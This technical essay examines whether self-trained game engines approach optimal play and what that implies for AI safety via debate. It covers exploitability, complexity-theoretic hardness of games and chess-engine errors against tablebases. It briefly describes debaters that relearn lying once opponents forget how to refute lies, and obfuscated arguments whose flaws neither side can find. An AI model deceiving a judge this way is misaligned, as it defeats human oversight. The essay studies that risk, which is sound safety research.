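# Do trained game players approach optimal play in hard positions, and what that means for AI debate

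## What debate assumes about its players, and what optimal play means

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could not have found the answer alone could still tell which side argued better, because each side gains by exposing the other's errors.

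The theory of debate describes what happens when both debaters play optimally, meaning that neither ever makes a move that worsens the result it can guarantee. Real debaters will be trained neural networks, and nobody has shown that training makes them play optimally. Programs that play chess, Go and similar games offer some evidence, because they learn through the same kind of competition and their moves in some positions can be checked against exact solutions.

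### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

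The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to reward the agent that said the most useful true thing. Debate is a way to train the system, which can then give its answer without debating.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The agents don't list every consideration for and against each place, and an agent that switches answers loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii at her second turn, Bob should have won, since Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska.

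In the 2018 forum thread *AI Safety via Debate*, the commenter Wei Dai objected that the example is unrealistic, asking why Alice would bring up the passport if she knows a strong counterargument is available. Irving agreed that the example is overly simple. The objection is a good one, and it shows how demanding optimal play is, since an optimal debater works out where each line of argument ends before starting it.

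Most of the intuition for debate comes from a comparison with Go. A beginner who sees one move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human, cannot tell whether the move is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two copies play to the end of the game, the beginner can count the score and see who won. The right first move depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is far too large for anyone to examine, and a single game follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree when strong players have chosen it. They describe AlphaZero itself as a case of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

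The outcome of a debate depends heavily on how strong the players are. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, the judge would have sent the traveller to Alaska, and the transcript would still have looked sound.

### What the guarantee leaves open

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues prove that if both players play optimally, a judge capable only of fast computations can settle any problem in a very large class known as PSPACE. For human judges, they rely on a claim they regard as empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it is true, they hope that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In that case, they also hope that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can find something close to such an equilibrium.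 They prefer the term "Nash equilibrium" to "optimal play" partly because players' limited capacity can make a game with nothing hidden behave like a game with hidden cards, since neither player can see what the other has worked out.

In section 5.5 they concede that no practical system will reach optimal play, so approximately optimal play is what matters. They hope that near the optimum both debaters still try to be honest and fall short only by overlooking arguments, but they call this "far from a solid argument". They add that much depends on how far the judge values a better argument over a flaw pointed out in the opponent's. They also separate the question of whether approximately optimal debaters tell the truth from the question of whether any practical training method finds such debaters. In the forum thread, Irving admitted to being dissatisfied with the available picture of near-optimal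 debates and said that the matter needed a lot of thought and experiment.

Section 5.6 discusses self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and they describe one way it might fail. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One debater could then go back to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to.

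Theory has advanced since 2018, but not far enough to close this gap. One classical result, restated in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), is that when both players of a zero-sum game use "no-regret" learning rules, the average of all their past strategies converges to an equilibrium. A no-regret rule is one whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. But developers of neural networks keep the last network, not the average. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) explains that the last strategy under plain gradient self-play can circle the equilibrium forever, like two rock-paper-scissors players who each keep switching to beat the other. Adding a pull towards a reference strategy can stop the circling. Savcı's version of this method has been proven to converge once play is close to equilibrium, but convergence from any starting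 point remains a conjecture.

Zhang (2026) proves a stronger result in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. When two players learn independently, each seeing only the state of the game and its own actions and payoffs, the strategies they actually play approach equilibrium. After t rounds the remaining gap shrinks roughly as t to the power −1/4, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. The proof covers games with finitely many states and assumes that, whatever strategies the players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most some bound L. Debate does not satisfy that assumption, because if Alice never mentions passports, the players never reach the positions that follow from mentioning them, however many debates they hold. Even where the assumption holds, L cannot be much smaller than the number of states, because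 at least one state must occur no more often than an equal share of the time. The number of rounds the guarantee requires grows in proportion to L, so it is too large to be practical for chess, let alone for arguments in English.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make the related complaint from learning theory that a winning strategy for the correct answer may exist even if no learner can find it. They point out that earlier theory mostly analysed the game for a known judge, whereas debaters in training must work out from the verdicts how the judge decides.

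### Game value, optimal play and mistakes

We can define the terms exactly using a very small game. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. We can solve the game by working backwards from the end. With one counter left, the player to move takes it and wins. With two left, the player to move wins by taking both, but taking only one lets the opponent take the last counter. With three left, the player to move must leave one or two, and the opponent can win from either, so three is a losing position for the player to move. With four left, the player to move should take one, which leaves the opponent in the losing position of three. Taking two would leave two, from which the opponent can win.

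| Counters left | Game value for the player to move | Moves that keep the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | take one |
| 2 | win | take two |
| 3 | loss | either |
| 4 | win | take one |
| 5 | win | take two |
| 6 | loss | either |

The pattern continues, with every multiple of three lost for the player to move. From any other pile, the winning move is to leave a multiple of three.

The middle column gives the game value of each position, which is the result when both sides play perfectly from there on. Optimal play means always choosing a move that keeps the game value. A mistake is a move that worsens it for the player who makes it, such as taking two from a pile of four. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) define errors in chess this way in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. Under this definition, a player in a lost position can't make a mistake, because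 the value is already as bad as it can be. Winning slowly is not a mistake if the player keeps a winning position throughout, and neither is choosing a tame drawing move over one that sets the opponent harder problems.

Anderson and colleagues also explain why a strong chess program cannot serve as the standard. Such a program may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, and its top-ranked move is not guaranteed to be correct. No computer can work out the true value of most chess positions. For positions with few pieces, however, programmers have worked backwards from finished games, as in the table above, and stored every value in a database called a tablebase.

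Superhuman play is a different standard from optimal play because it compares a program with people. A program can beat every human, or every other program, and still make mistakes that none of them can exploit. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) therefore treats strong play and perfect play as separate things to test.

### How an AlphaZero-type engine works

The best-known design for a self-taught game engine is that of AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Writers often call the parts that produce these outputs the policy network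 and the value network, although AlphaZero uses one network for both. Before each move, the engine runs a Monte Carlo tree search. It explores many short continuations, favouring moves that the policy network rates as likely, that have led to good value estimates, and that it has not yet tried often. The search returns new move probabilities, π, based on how often it tried each move, and the engine picks its move from these. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional program that it beat without losing any of 100 games. In self-play, the engine makes the moves for both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, so that v moves towards the actual result and p towards the probabilities that the search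 found. The improved network guides the searches that produce the next training games. Plaat (2020), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, describes self-play methods as ones that learn which examples to train on.

This procedure never uses the game value. The result z comes from a game between two fallible copies of the same player, and the training error is averaged over the positions those copies reach. Silver and colleagues add random noise to the move choices so that the copies reach a somewhat wider range of positions.

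### Three meanings of "near-optimal"

"Near-optimal" could mean that a trained player makes few mistakes on average over the positions it meets, or that it makes few even in the positions where it errs most. It could also mean that the player has low exploitability, meaning that no opponent, however well prepared, gains much against it. People treat these claims as interchangeable, but a player can satisfy one while failing the others.

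Exploitability has a formula. Score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Let V be the game value for the player in question, and let u(π, σ) be the player's expected score with strategy π when the opponent uses strategy σ. Then

exploitability(π) = V − (the minimum of u(π, σ) over all opponent strategies σ).

The strategy σ that achieves the minimum is the best response to π. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, sum this quantity over the two players and call the result NashConv; halving it gives a single figure for the pair. An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. As *OpenSpiel* (2019) notes, approximate equilibria still guarantee a result against the worst possible opponent, which is the main attraction of exact equilibria.

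Suppose the game with counters starts from a pile of 100, and a player moves first. This player correctly leaves a multiple of three whenever it can, except that it takes two from a pile of four. It takes one from lost piles. It makes one mistake over the hundred possible piles, so its average accuracy is 99 percent. Yet its exploitability is 1, the highest possible, because an opponent can beat it every time. The player opens by leaving 99 and keeps leaving multiples of three until the opponent faces six. The opponent takes two, leaving four. The player then takes two, and the opponent takes the last two and wins.

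Self-play would not reveal the flaw. A copy of this player in the second seat takes one counter from each lost pile, so the first player meets piles of 98, 95, 92 and so on down to 5 and 2. It never meets a pile of four, and it wins every game. Irving and colleagues want debaters of matched strength, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, so they propose using the same network for both sides. This deals with that danger, but two copies of one network also share their blind spots. A little random exploration would soon reach the pile of four in so small a game, but it might miss a similar flaw in Go, which has about 10 to the power 170 decision points.

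Mistakes in the worst positions affect exploitability less directly. A chess player who always opens with the king's pawn loses nothing by playing badly in positions that arise only from other first moves. But small error rates add up over a game. Suppose the player with the counters errs at random on one move in a hundred, whatever the pile. It makes up to 34 moves in a game, and a perfect opponent wins after any single mistake, so it loses about 29 percent of the games it should win.

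Exploitability scores also need careful reading. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, although it is the better player. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find the winning line. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in large games, because that requires searching the whole game tree. The amount a trained attacker wins gives only a lower bound, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit.

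Poker programs that are strong in competition can still be highly exploitable. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined leading programs from the annual computer poker competition. Matches among the top three programs of 2016 were all decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. They then built a simple attacker that knew each program's strategy and looked only one action ahead. It won whole big blinds per hand. A player that folds every hand loses just 0.75 of a big blind per hand, so each program they tested would have lost less to the attacker by always folding. The programs all worked from simplified versions of the game that grouped similar hands together, and this simplification accounted for much of the loss. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) examines whether higher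 average strength eventually brings worst-case robustness.

A guarantee about equilibria requires low exploitability, because an equilibrium has to hold against every strategy the opponent might adopt, including strategies that never came up in training. If Alice's exploitability is a and Bob's is b, then Alice already scores at least V − a and could never score more than V + b by switching strategies, so she can gain at most a + b. The same holds for Bob. Average accuracy gives no such bound, as the player with the blind spot shows. Accuracy in the worst positions gives one only if errors are rare enough to stay rare over a whole game. If the chance of a mistake is at most e in any position and the player makes at most T moves, exploitability is at most T times e.

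A game of chess always begins from the same position, but each debate begins from a new question, so exploitability can be averaged over questions. A debater with an average exploitability of 0.02 might be slightly beatable on every question, or entirely beatable on one in fifty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between debate protocols. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guarantees honest debaters on all but a small fraction of questions, while the paper's own protocol guarantees that honesty wins on each question. An average doesn't show which questions are in the small fraction, and the hard questions, which are the ones people would want debate for, are the most likely to be in it.

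## Proofs that perfect play is intractable in general

Better training can remove some of a player's mistakes, but for certain games, no fast program can judge every position correctly, however it is made. Researchers in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems require, have proved this for several board games. Complexity theory also explains why optimal debaters could answer such a wide range of questions, and that explanation implies that fast programs probably cannot debate optimally.

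### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with n, the length of the problem's description. Growth no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, is polynomial, and theorists treat polynomial time as the rough limit of what is practical. Growth such as 2ⁿ is exponential. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

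| Class | Yes-or-no problems in the class | Counterpart in debate |
|---|---|---|
| P | a computer can solve them in polynomial time | the judge answers alone |
| NP | a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right evidence | one agent supplies evidence and the judge checks it |
| PSPACE | a computer can solve them with polynomial memory, however long it takes | two agents debate, with a polynomial number of statements |
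| EXPTIME | a computer can solve them in exponential time | two agents each exchange private messages with a judge who makes random choices |

In the variant of debate that matches EXPTIME, neither agent sees the messages between the other agent and the judge. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that, with optimal play and a polynomial number of messages, this variant can decide every problem in EXPTIME.

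The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example of an NP problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a much faster way to find one than trying every group.

Each class in the table contains the classes above it. PSPACE lies within EXPTIME because a computer with s bits of memory has only about 2 to the power s possible states, so it either finishes within that many steps or repeats itself forever. P and EXPTIME differ because, as Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, extra time lets computers solve more problems. Their proof describes a slow program that reads the code of any fast program, simulates the fast program running on its own code, and gives the opposite answer, so no fast program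 can match it. At least one of the steps from P to NP to PSPACE to EXPTIME must therefore add new problems, but nobody has proved which.

A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE has a fast translation into it, called a reduction. It is PSPACE-complete if it is also in PSPACE. A fast algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. The terms EXPTIME-hard and EXPTIME-complete work the same way.

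### A game played on a formula

The standard PSPACE-complete problem is itself a game. Take three variables, x, y and z. Alice sets x to true or false, then Bob sets y, then Alice sets z. Alice wins if this formula comes out true, and Bob wins if it comes out false:

(x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z)

| Alice sets x | Bob sets y | Alice's best z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Alice |
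| true | false | false | Alice |
| false | true | true | Alice |
| false | false | either | Bob |

Alice wins by setting x to true and then setting z to whatever value Bob chose for y. If she sets x to false, Bob can set y to false, and the first bracket fails whatever she does next. Setting x to false is therefore a mistake, although Bob might not exploit it if he plays carelessly. The order of the moves also matters, because if Alice had to set z before Bob set y, he would choose the opposite value and win.

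With three variables, the table is small enough to write out by hand, but with n variables the game can go 2ⁿ ways. A program can try these one at a time and remember only the current line of play, so the problem needs little memory and belongs to PSPACE. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved in 1973 that it is also PSPACE-hard.

### Why optimal debate reaches all of PSPACE

The theorem about debate follows almost immediately. Irving and colleagues translate any problem in PSPACE into a formula game in which Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Each statement sets one or more variables, and the judge evaluates the finished formula in polynomial time. The translation guarantees that Alice can force a win exactly when the true answer is "yes", so if both debaters play optimally, the one with the right answer wins.

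The translation works by repeated halving. Irving and colleagues describe the same idea as a debate about a long simulation:

1. Alice claims that a computation starting in state A reaches state B after T steps.
2. She writes down the state M that the computation is in at the halfway point.
3. Bob chooses which half to dispute, A to M or M to B.
4. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, and the judge checks that step.

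Even if T is 2 to the power 100, the debate takes only 100 rounds. Each state is short enough to write down because the computation uses only polynomial memory. If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the true midpoint every time, and Bob never finds a false half to dispute. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she invents, so Bob can keep choosing a false half until the judge is left with a single false step to check. Replacing each bit of each state with a true-or-false variable turns this debate into a formula game.

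The length of a debate determines how much it can settle. With one statement, optimal debate can solve problems in NP. Each further statement moves it up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes, and it reaches PSPACE only if the number of statements can grow with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only", since they do not expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE. They take the results to show that debate could be limited only by the power of the debaters and people's ability to train them.

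### What optimal play would cost the debaters

That limit is severe, because the theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power and they need it. Suppose one polynomial-time program played Alice's side optimally in every formula game, and another played Bob's. Having them play a game once would reveal its value. A game with n variables lasts n moves, and each move takes polynomial time, as does evaluating the formula at the end. The two programs would therefore solve a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time, and P would equal PSPACE, which almost no complexity theorist believes. Optimal debate is powerful because its outcome can settle any question in PSPACE, and that same fact puts optimal play out of reach of fast programs.

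An example from Irving and colleagues shows how much computation perfect play can require. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until the judge only has to test a single number. That test is easy, but in 2018 the fastest known way to count the primes below an n-bit number exactly took about 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^30 steps for a 200-bit number. An honest Alice could estimate the total very closely, but she could not state it exactly, and Bob could not tell which half contained her error. Researchers call an argument with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate an obfuscated argument.

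Neural networks do not fit the theory exactly, because a developer can train a new network for each size of game and spend as long as necessary training it. Even if P differs from PSPACE, small, fast, perfect networks could exist for every size but take exponentially long to find. Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that this is unlikely. They proved that if such networks existed for every problem in PSPACE, optimal players would need only one statement and one reply to settle anything that a longer debate can settle.

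Later debate protocols reduce the work debaters must do but have not removed the problem. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists protocols for players with less computing power as an open question.

### Chess, Go, checkers and Hex on growing boards

A game can be easy to play perfectly even if it can go in an enormous number of ways. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel therefore rejects the common explanation that chess is difficult because it has so many possible games. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles. A nim game of moderate size has more possible moves than chess, yet a player can find a winning move with simple arithmetic. A proof that a game is hard has to rule out such shortcuts.

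These proofs concern generalized games, which extend a board game to an n × n board for every n. They address how the time needed to decide who wins from a given position grows with n. In 1981, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein settled this question for chess, and Reisch settled it for Hex, in which players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved a weaker result for Go in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* (1980). Robson settled the question for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984.

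| Game | Rules assumed | Deciding who wins is |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | one king per side, more of the other pieces as the board grows, no fifty-move rule | EXPTIME-complete |
| Checkers | no limit on the number of moves without a capture | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go, basic ko rule | no immediate return to the previous position | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go, no ko rule | ordinary captures and scoring | PSPACE-hard |
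| Hex | standard rules | PSPACE-complete |

No polynomial-time program can decide every position of generalized chess, checkers, or Go with the basic ko rule. These results are unconditional because P and EXPTIME are known to differ. The result for Hex depends on the unproven assumption that P and PSPACE differ, since a polynomial-time program for Hex would exist if they were equal.

The difference in complexity between Hex and chess comes largely from how long a game can last. Every move in Hex fills a cell, so a game on an n×n board ends within n² moves, and a program can search every line of play with polynomial memory. In generalized chess without the fifty-move rule, a forced win can take exponentially many moves. A program can still find the answer in exponential time by listing every position and working backwards from finished games. The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw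 after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Captures and pawn moves eventually run out, so the rule makes the length of the game polynomial and puts the problem in PSPACE. Storer proved in 1983 that chess with a polynomial limit on the number of moves is PSPACE-complete.

The length of a game also matters for debate. Two debaters could settle who is winning a Hex position by playing it out in front of the judge. They could not do this with a chess position that takes exponentially many moves to win, because the judge would never see the end. However, a long game is not necessarily hard to play well. Fraenkel remarks that a strategy can be good even if the game it wins lasts exponentially long. Playing well is intractable when computing the next move takes that long.

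The result for Go depends on the ko rule. The basic rule forbids a player to recapture a stone immediately if that would restore the previous position. Many rule sets use a stronger version, superko, which forbids a return to any earlier position. The legal moves then depend on the whole history of the game, so a program can no longer work backwards from a list of board positions. Robson's proof that Go is EXPTIME-hard relies on repeated ko captures and does not carry over to superko. Lichtenstein and Sipser's proof still holds under superko, because ko never arises in the positions they construct.

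Lichtenstein and Sipser also concede that their theorem does not directly apply to a game that starts from an empty board, and the same is true of the other proofs. That case can be very different, as in Hex, where the first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. This proof establishes who wins on a board of any size without identifying a winning move.

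### How to build a hard position

Lichtenstein and Sipser construct their hard Go positions from formula games, using an intermediate game based on one that children play. In the children's game, players take turns naming places without repeating any, and each name must begin with the last letter of the one before. In the general version, players take turns moving a marker along arrows between points and may not return to a point. A player who cannot move loses.

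Each variable is represented by a diamond of arrows with two routes, one for "true" and one for "false". Alice chooses the route for her variables, and Bob chooses for his. After the last diamond, Bob names a bracket of the formula that he thinks is false, and Alice names a term in that bracket that she thinks is true. The arrows then lead back to the point on the route for the value that makes the term true. If the marker has already been there, Bob cannot move and Alice wins. If it has not, Bob moves there, and Alice loses because her only next move is to a point the marker has already visited.

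In the formula above, suppose Alice makes the mistake of setting x to false and Bob replies by setting y to false. At the end Bob names the bracket (x or y). Whichever variable Alice picks, the marker took the "false" route through its diamond, so the point on the "true" route is still free and she loses.

The final stage turns this network of arrows into a Go position, with Black playing Alice's part and White playing Bob's. Black has almost surrounded a white group so large that its survival decides the game. The group can escape through only one gap, and to survive it must connect to another white group that Black can't capture. The gap leads into narrow channels with the same layout as the arrows. At a junction where White chooses the path, White plays at the entrance to one channel, Black has to block the other, and two more forced moves carry the play into the chosen channel. If White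 plays elsewhere, Black wins in two moves. If Black fails to block, White captures three stones and connects to safety. Where a channel leads back into a diamond, the stones left from the earlier pass through it determine whether White gets through.

Almost every move in such a position is easy to find, because a wrong one loses within a few moves. But at a junction, both channels look equally good at first, and a bad choice shows only at the end, after the players have set every variable. An engine that looks a few moves ahead would find all the forced replies but could still choose the wrong channel.

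### Approximately optimal play can be just as hard

Real debaters would play only approximately optimally, and in some games even approximately optimal play is intractable. In the 1990s Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor studied what they called probabilistically checkable debate systems, in which the judge checks only a few randomly chosen bits of the transcript. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a debate, with the judge reading a constant number of bits however long the debate is. Alice can play so that the judge always accepts if the true answer is "yes", and Bob can play so that the judge usually rejects if it is "no".

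They used this result to study a formula game in which the score is the fraction of brackets that are true. Alice tries to maximize the score and Bob tries to minimize it. The judge in their debates uses so little randomness that it has only polynomially many possible spot checks. Each check depends on a constant number of bits, so a few short brackets can express it. Joining the brackets for all the checks gives one formula. When the answer is "yes", Alice can make every bracket true, so the game value V is 1. When it is "no", Bob can keep at least some fixed fraction δ of the brackets false, so V is at most 1 − δ. Reliably telling these two cases apart would solve a PSPACE-hard problem, and approximating V to within less than δ/2 would be enough to do so.

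The same holds for players with low exploitability. Suppose a fast program for Alice has exploitability a and a fast program for Bob has exploitability b. When they play each other, Alice's score lies between V − a and V + b. If a + b is less than δ, one game between them is enough to determine the answer. For example, with δ = 0.1 and a = b = 0.04, Alice scores at least 0.96 when the answer is "yes" and at most 0.94 when it is "no". So unless P equals PSPACE, no pair of fast programs can play all these games with a combined exploitability below δ.

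The theorem excludes only errors smaller than δ, and players with larger errors might still be useful. However, Alice loses only a little in the scored game if she gets one bracket wrong, while a single error in an ordinary debate can turn a win into a loss.

### What rests on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which theorists had based many estimates of how long hard problems take. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a formula true when each bracket contains three terms. This is a formula game in which Alice sets every variable and Bob has no moves. According to the hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

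Fortnow describes the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is 2 raised to a power that grows like n·log log n/√(log n), which is slightly slower than n itself. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation. Neither result settles whether P equals NP or PSPACE, and the hardness proofs for games rest on different foundations:

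| Claim about the hardest positions | What it rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized chess, checkers and Go with basic ko need more than polynomial time | P ≠ EXPTIME, which is proved | unaffected |
| Hex, formula games and optimal debate need more than polynomial time | P ≠ PSPACE, which is unproved | still open |
| A formula game with n variables needs at least 2 to the power cn steps | the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false | may be true, but has lost its support |

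The reductions also still hold, so a fast program for Hex would give a fast program for every problem in PSPACE. But theorists can no longer be as precise about how fast the difficulty grows. A formula with n variables and a proportional number of brackets fits onto a Go board whose side is proportional to n. The hypothesis therefore implied that deciding the hardest positions on an N × N board takes at least 2 to the power cN steps, for some constant c. That could still be true. Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences, and that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It also does not cover games in which an opponent sets some of the variables.

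The refutation is still a reason to re-examine why theorists believe P and PSPACE differ. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier on why theorists believe P differs from NP. One reason is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. That reason looks weaker now, since many people had also failed to find the kind of algorithm that refuted the hypothesis. The notes give more weight to the fact that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would lead to fast algorithms for every problem in NP. This reason is stronger still for PSPACE, which contains all of NP.

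Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation. He raised it to 96 percent in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a similar separation, VP ≠ VNP, for computations that use only addition and multiplication. Anyone who believes that P ≠ NP should be at least as confident that P ≠ PSPACE, because the second claim follows from the first. If P equalled NP, fast programs could settle every debate with a fixed number of statements, but P might still differ from PSPACE, and debates whose length grows with the question would then remain intractable. A proof either way does not seem close. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the November proof provides no technique for separating the ordinary classes.

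### Fixed boards and typical positions

None of these theorems applies to the chess that people play. An 8 × 8 board has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the correct move for each one, and a program could look it up in constant time. Lichtenstein and Sipser say the same of the 19 × 19 Go board. Such a table would be too large to build, but the theorems do not rule out a compact program that plays just as well on a board of fixed size.

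Results about how running time grows with input size can also be irrelevant at any size that matters. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) calculates how large an input must be before the new 3-SAT algorithm does better than trying every possibility. The version with the best running time is the same as exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, so it helps only on inputs too large for any computer to store.

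The theorems also concern only the hardest positions of each size. A program could play correctly in all but a tiny fraction of positions without contradicting the theorems, and the positions the reductions produce look nothing like those in real games. Fortnow similarly argues that even if P differs from NP, existing solvers and neural networks may work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

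This reassurance is weaker for games than for most computing, because the opponent helps to choose the positions. A losing player, like a debater defending a false answer, gives up nothing by steering towards positions where the other side is most likely to make a mistake. A delivery company's routing problems, by contrast, do not get harder as the company gets better at solving them. How much steering helps the losing side depends on whether such positions exist in the actual game and whether that side can reach them.

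## Chess engines measured against endgame tablebases

Strong chess engines make mistakes, and when few pieces remain, researchers can count exactly how many positions they get wrong. A group at the University of Alberta has done this for two leading engines. With four pieces left, a well-trained engine using a small search errs in a few dozen positions per million. It errs more often in the one five-piece ending the group tested with search. Many of the mistakes that remain despite the search have a common cause.

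### Building a tablebase

Programmers build a tablebase for one combination of pieces at a time, such as king and rook against king:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position marked lost.
4. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position marked won.
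5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they mark nothing new. The remaining positions are draws.

The same procedure gives the distance to mate, counted in plies (a ply is one move by one player). Captures and promotions lead to other combinations of pieces, so the smaller tables have to be built first. The main obstacle is the size of the tables, which Anderson and colleagues put at more than a hundred terabytes for the seven-piece set of 2016.

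Engines can also consult tablebases during games, though this doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2018, Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* described a version that could look up whether some positions were won but not how to make progress in them. It would give up material to reach a position that the table listed as won, and then sometimes fail to win it. The mistakes described below come from engines playing without tablebases.

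A tablebase shows which moves are correct, but not how hard they are to find. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) uses a measure of this difficulty called decision depth. In a won position, it is the number of plies to mate if the winner plays the fastest win and the loser holds out as long as possible. In a drawn position where some moves lose, it is the number of plies to mate after the losing move that delays mate longest. For example, if three moves lose, allowing mate in 15, 15 and 17 plies, the decision depth is 17.

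### Leela Chess Zero with three and four pieces

Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained by AlphaZero's method. By 2020 it had passed AlphaZero's published strength. They compared two of its networks. The weak one, rated 1717, had received only 60 updates since random play. The strong one, rated 3062, was the best of its generation up to May 2021. Both ratings come from self-play. Each network chose one move per position, first without search and then with a Monte Carlo tree search of 400 or more simulations.

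*On the Road to Perfection?* tested every won or drawn position in which the choice of move could change the result, in three three-piece endings and six four-piece endings. In the four-piece endings, each side has two pieces and some chance of winning. Haque (2021), in a master's thesis of the same title, explains that a lone king against three pieces can at best draw, and rarely does.

In three-piece positions, the strong network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions without search, and none with 400 simulations. The next table shows its mistakes in four-piece positions, where each side has a king and the piece named.

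| Ending | Positions | No search | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 (0.15%) | 36 (0.0018%) | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 (0.25%) | 46 (0.0029%) | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 (0.01%) | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 (0.44%) | 423 (0.0089%) | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 (0.14%) | 13 (0.0003%) | 4 |
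| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 (0.24%) | 196 (0.0036%) | 26 |
| All six | 20,633,233 | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) | 89 |

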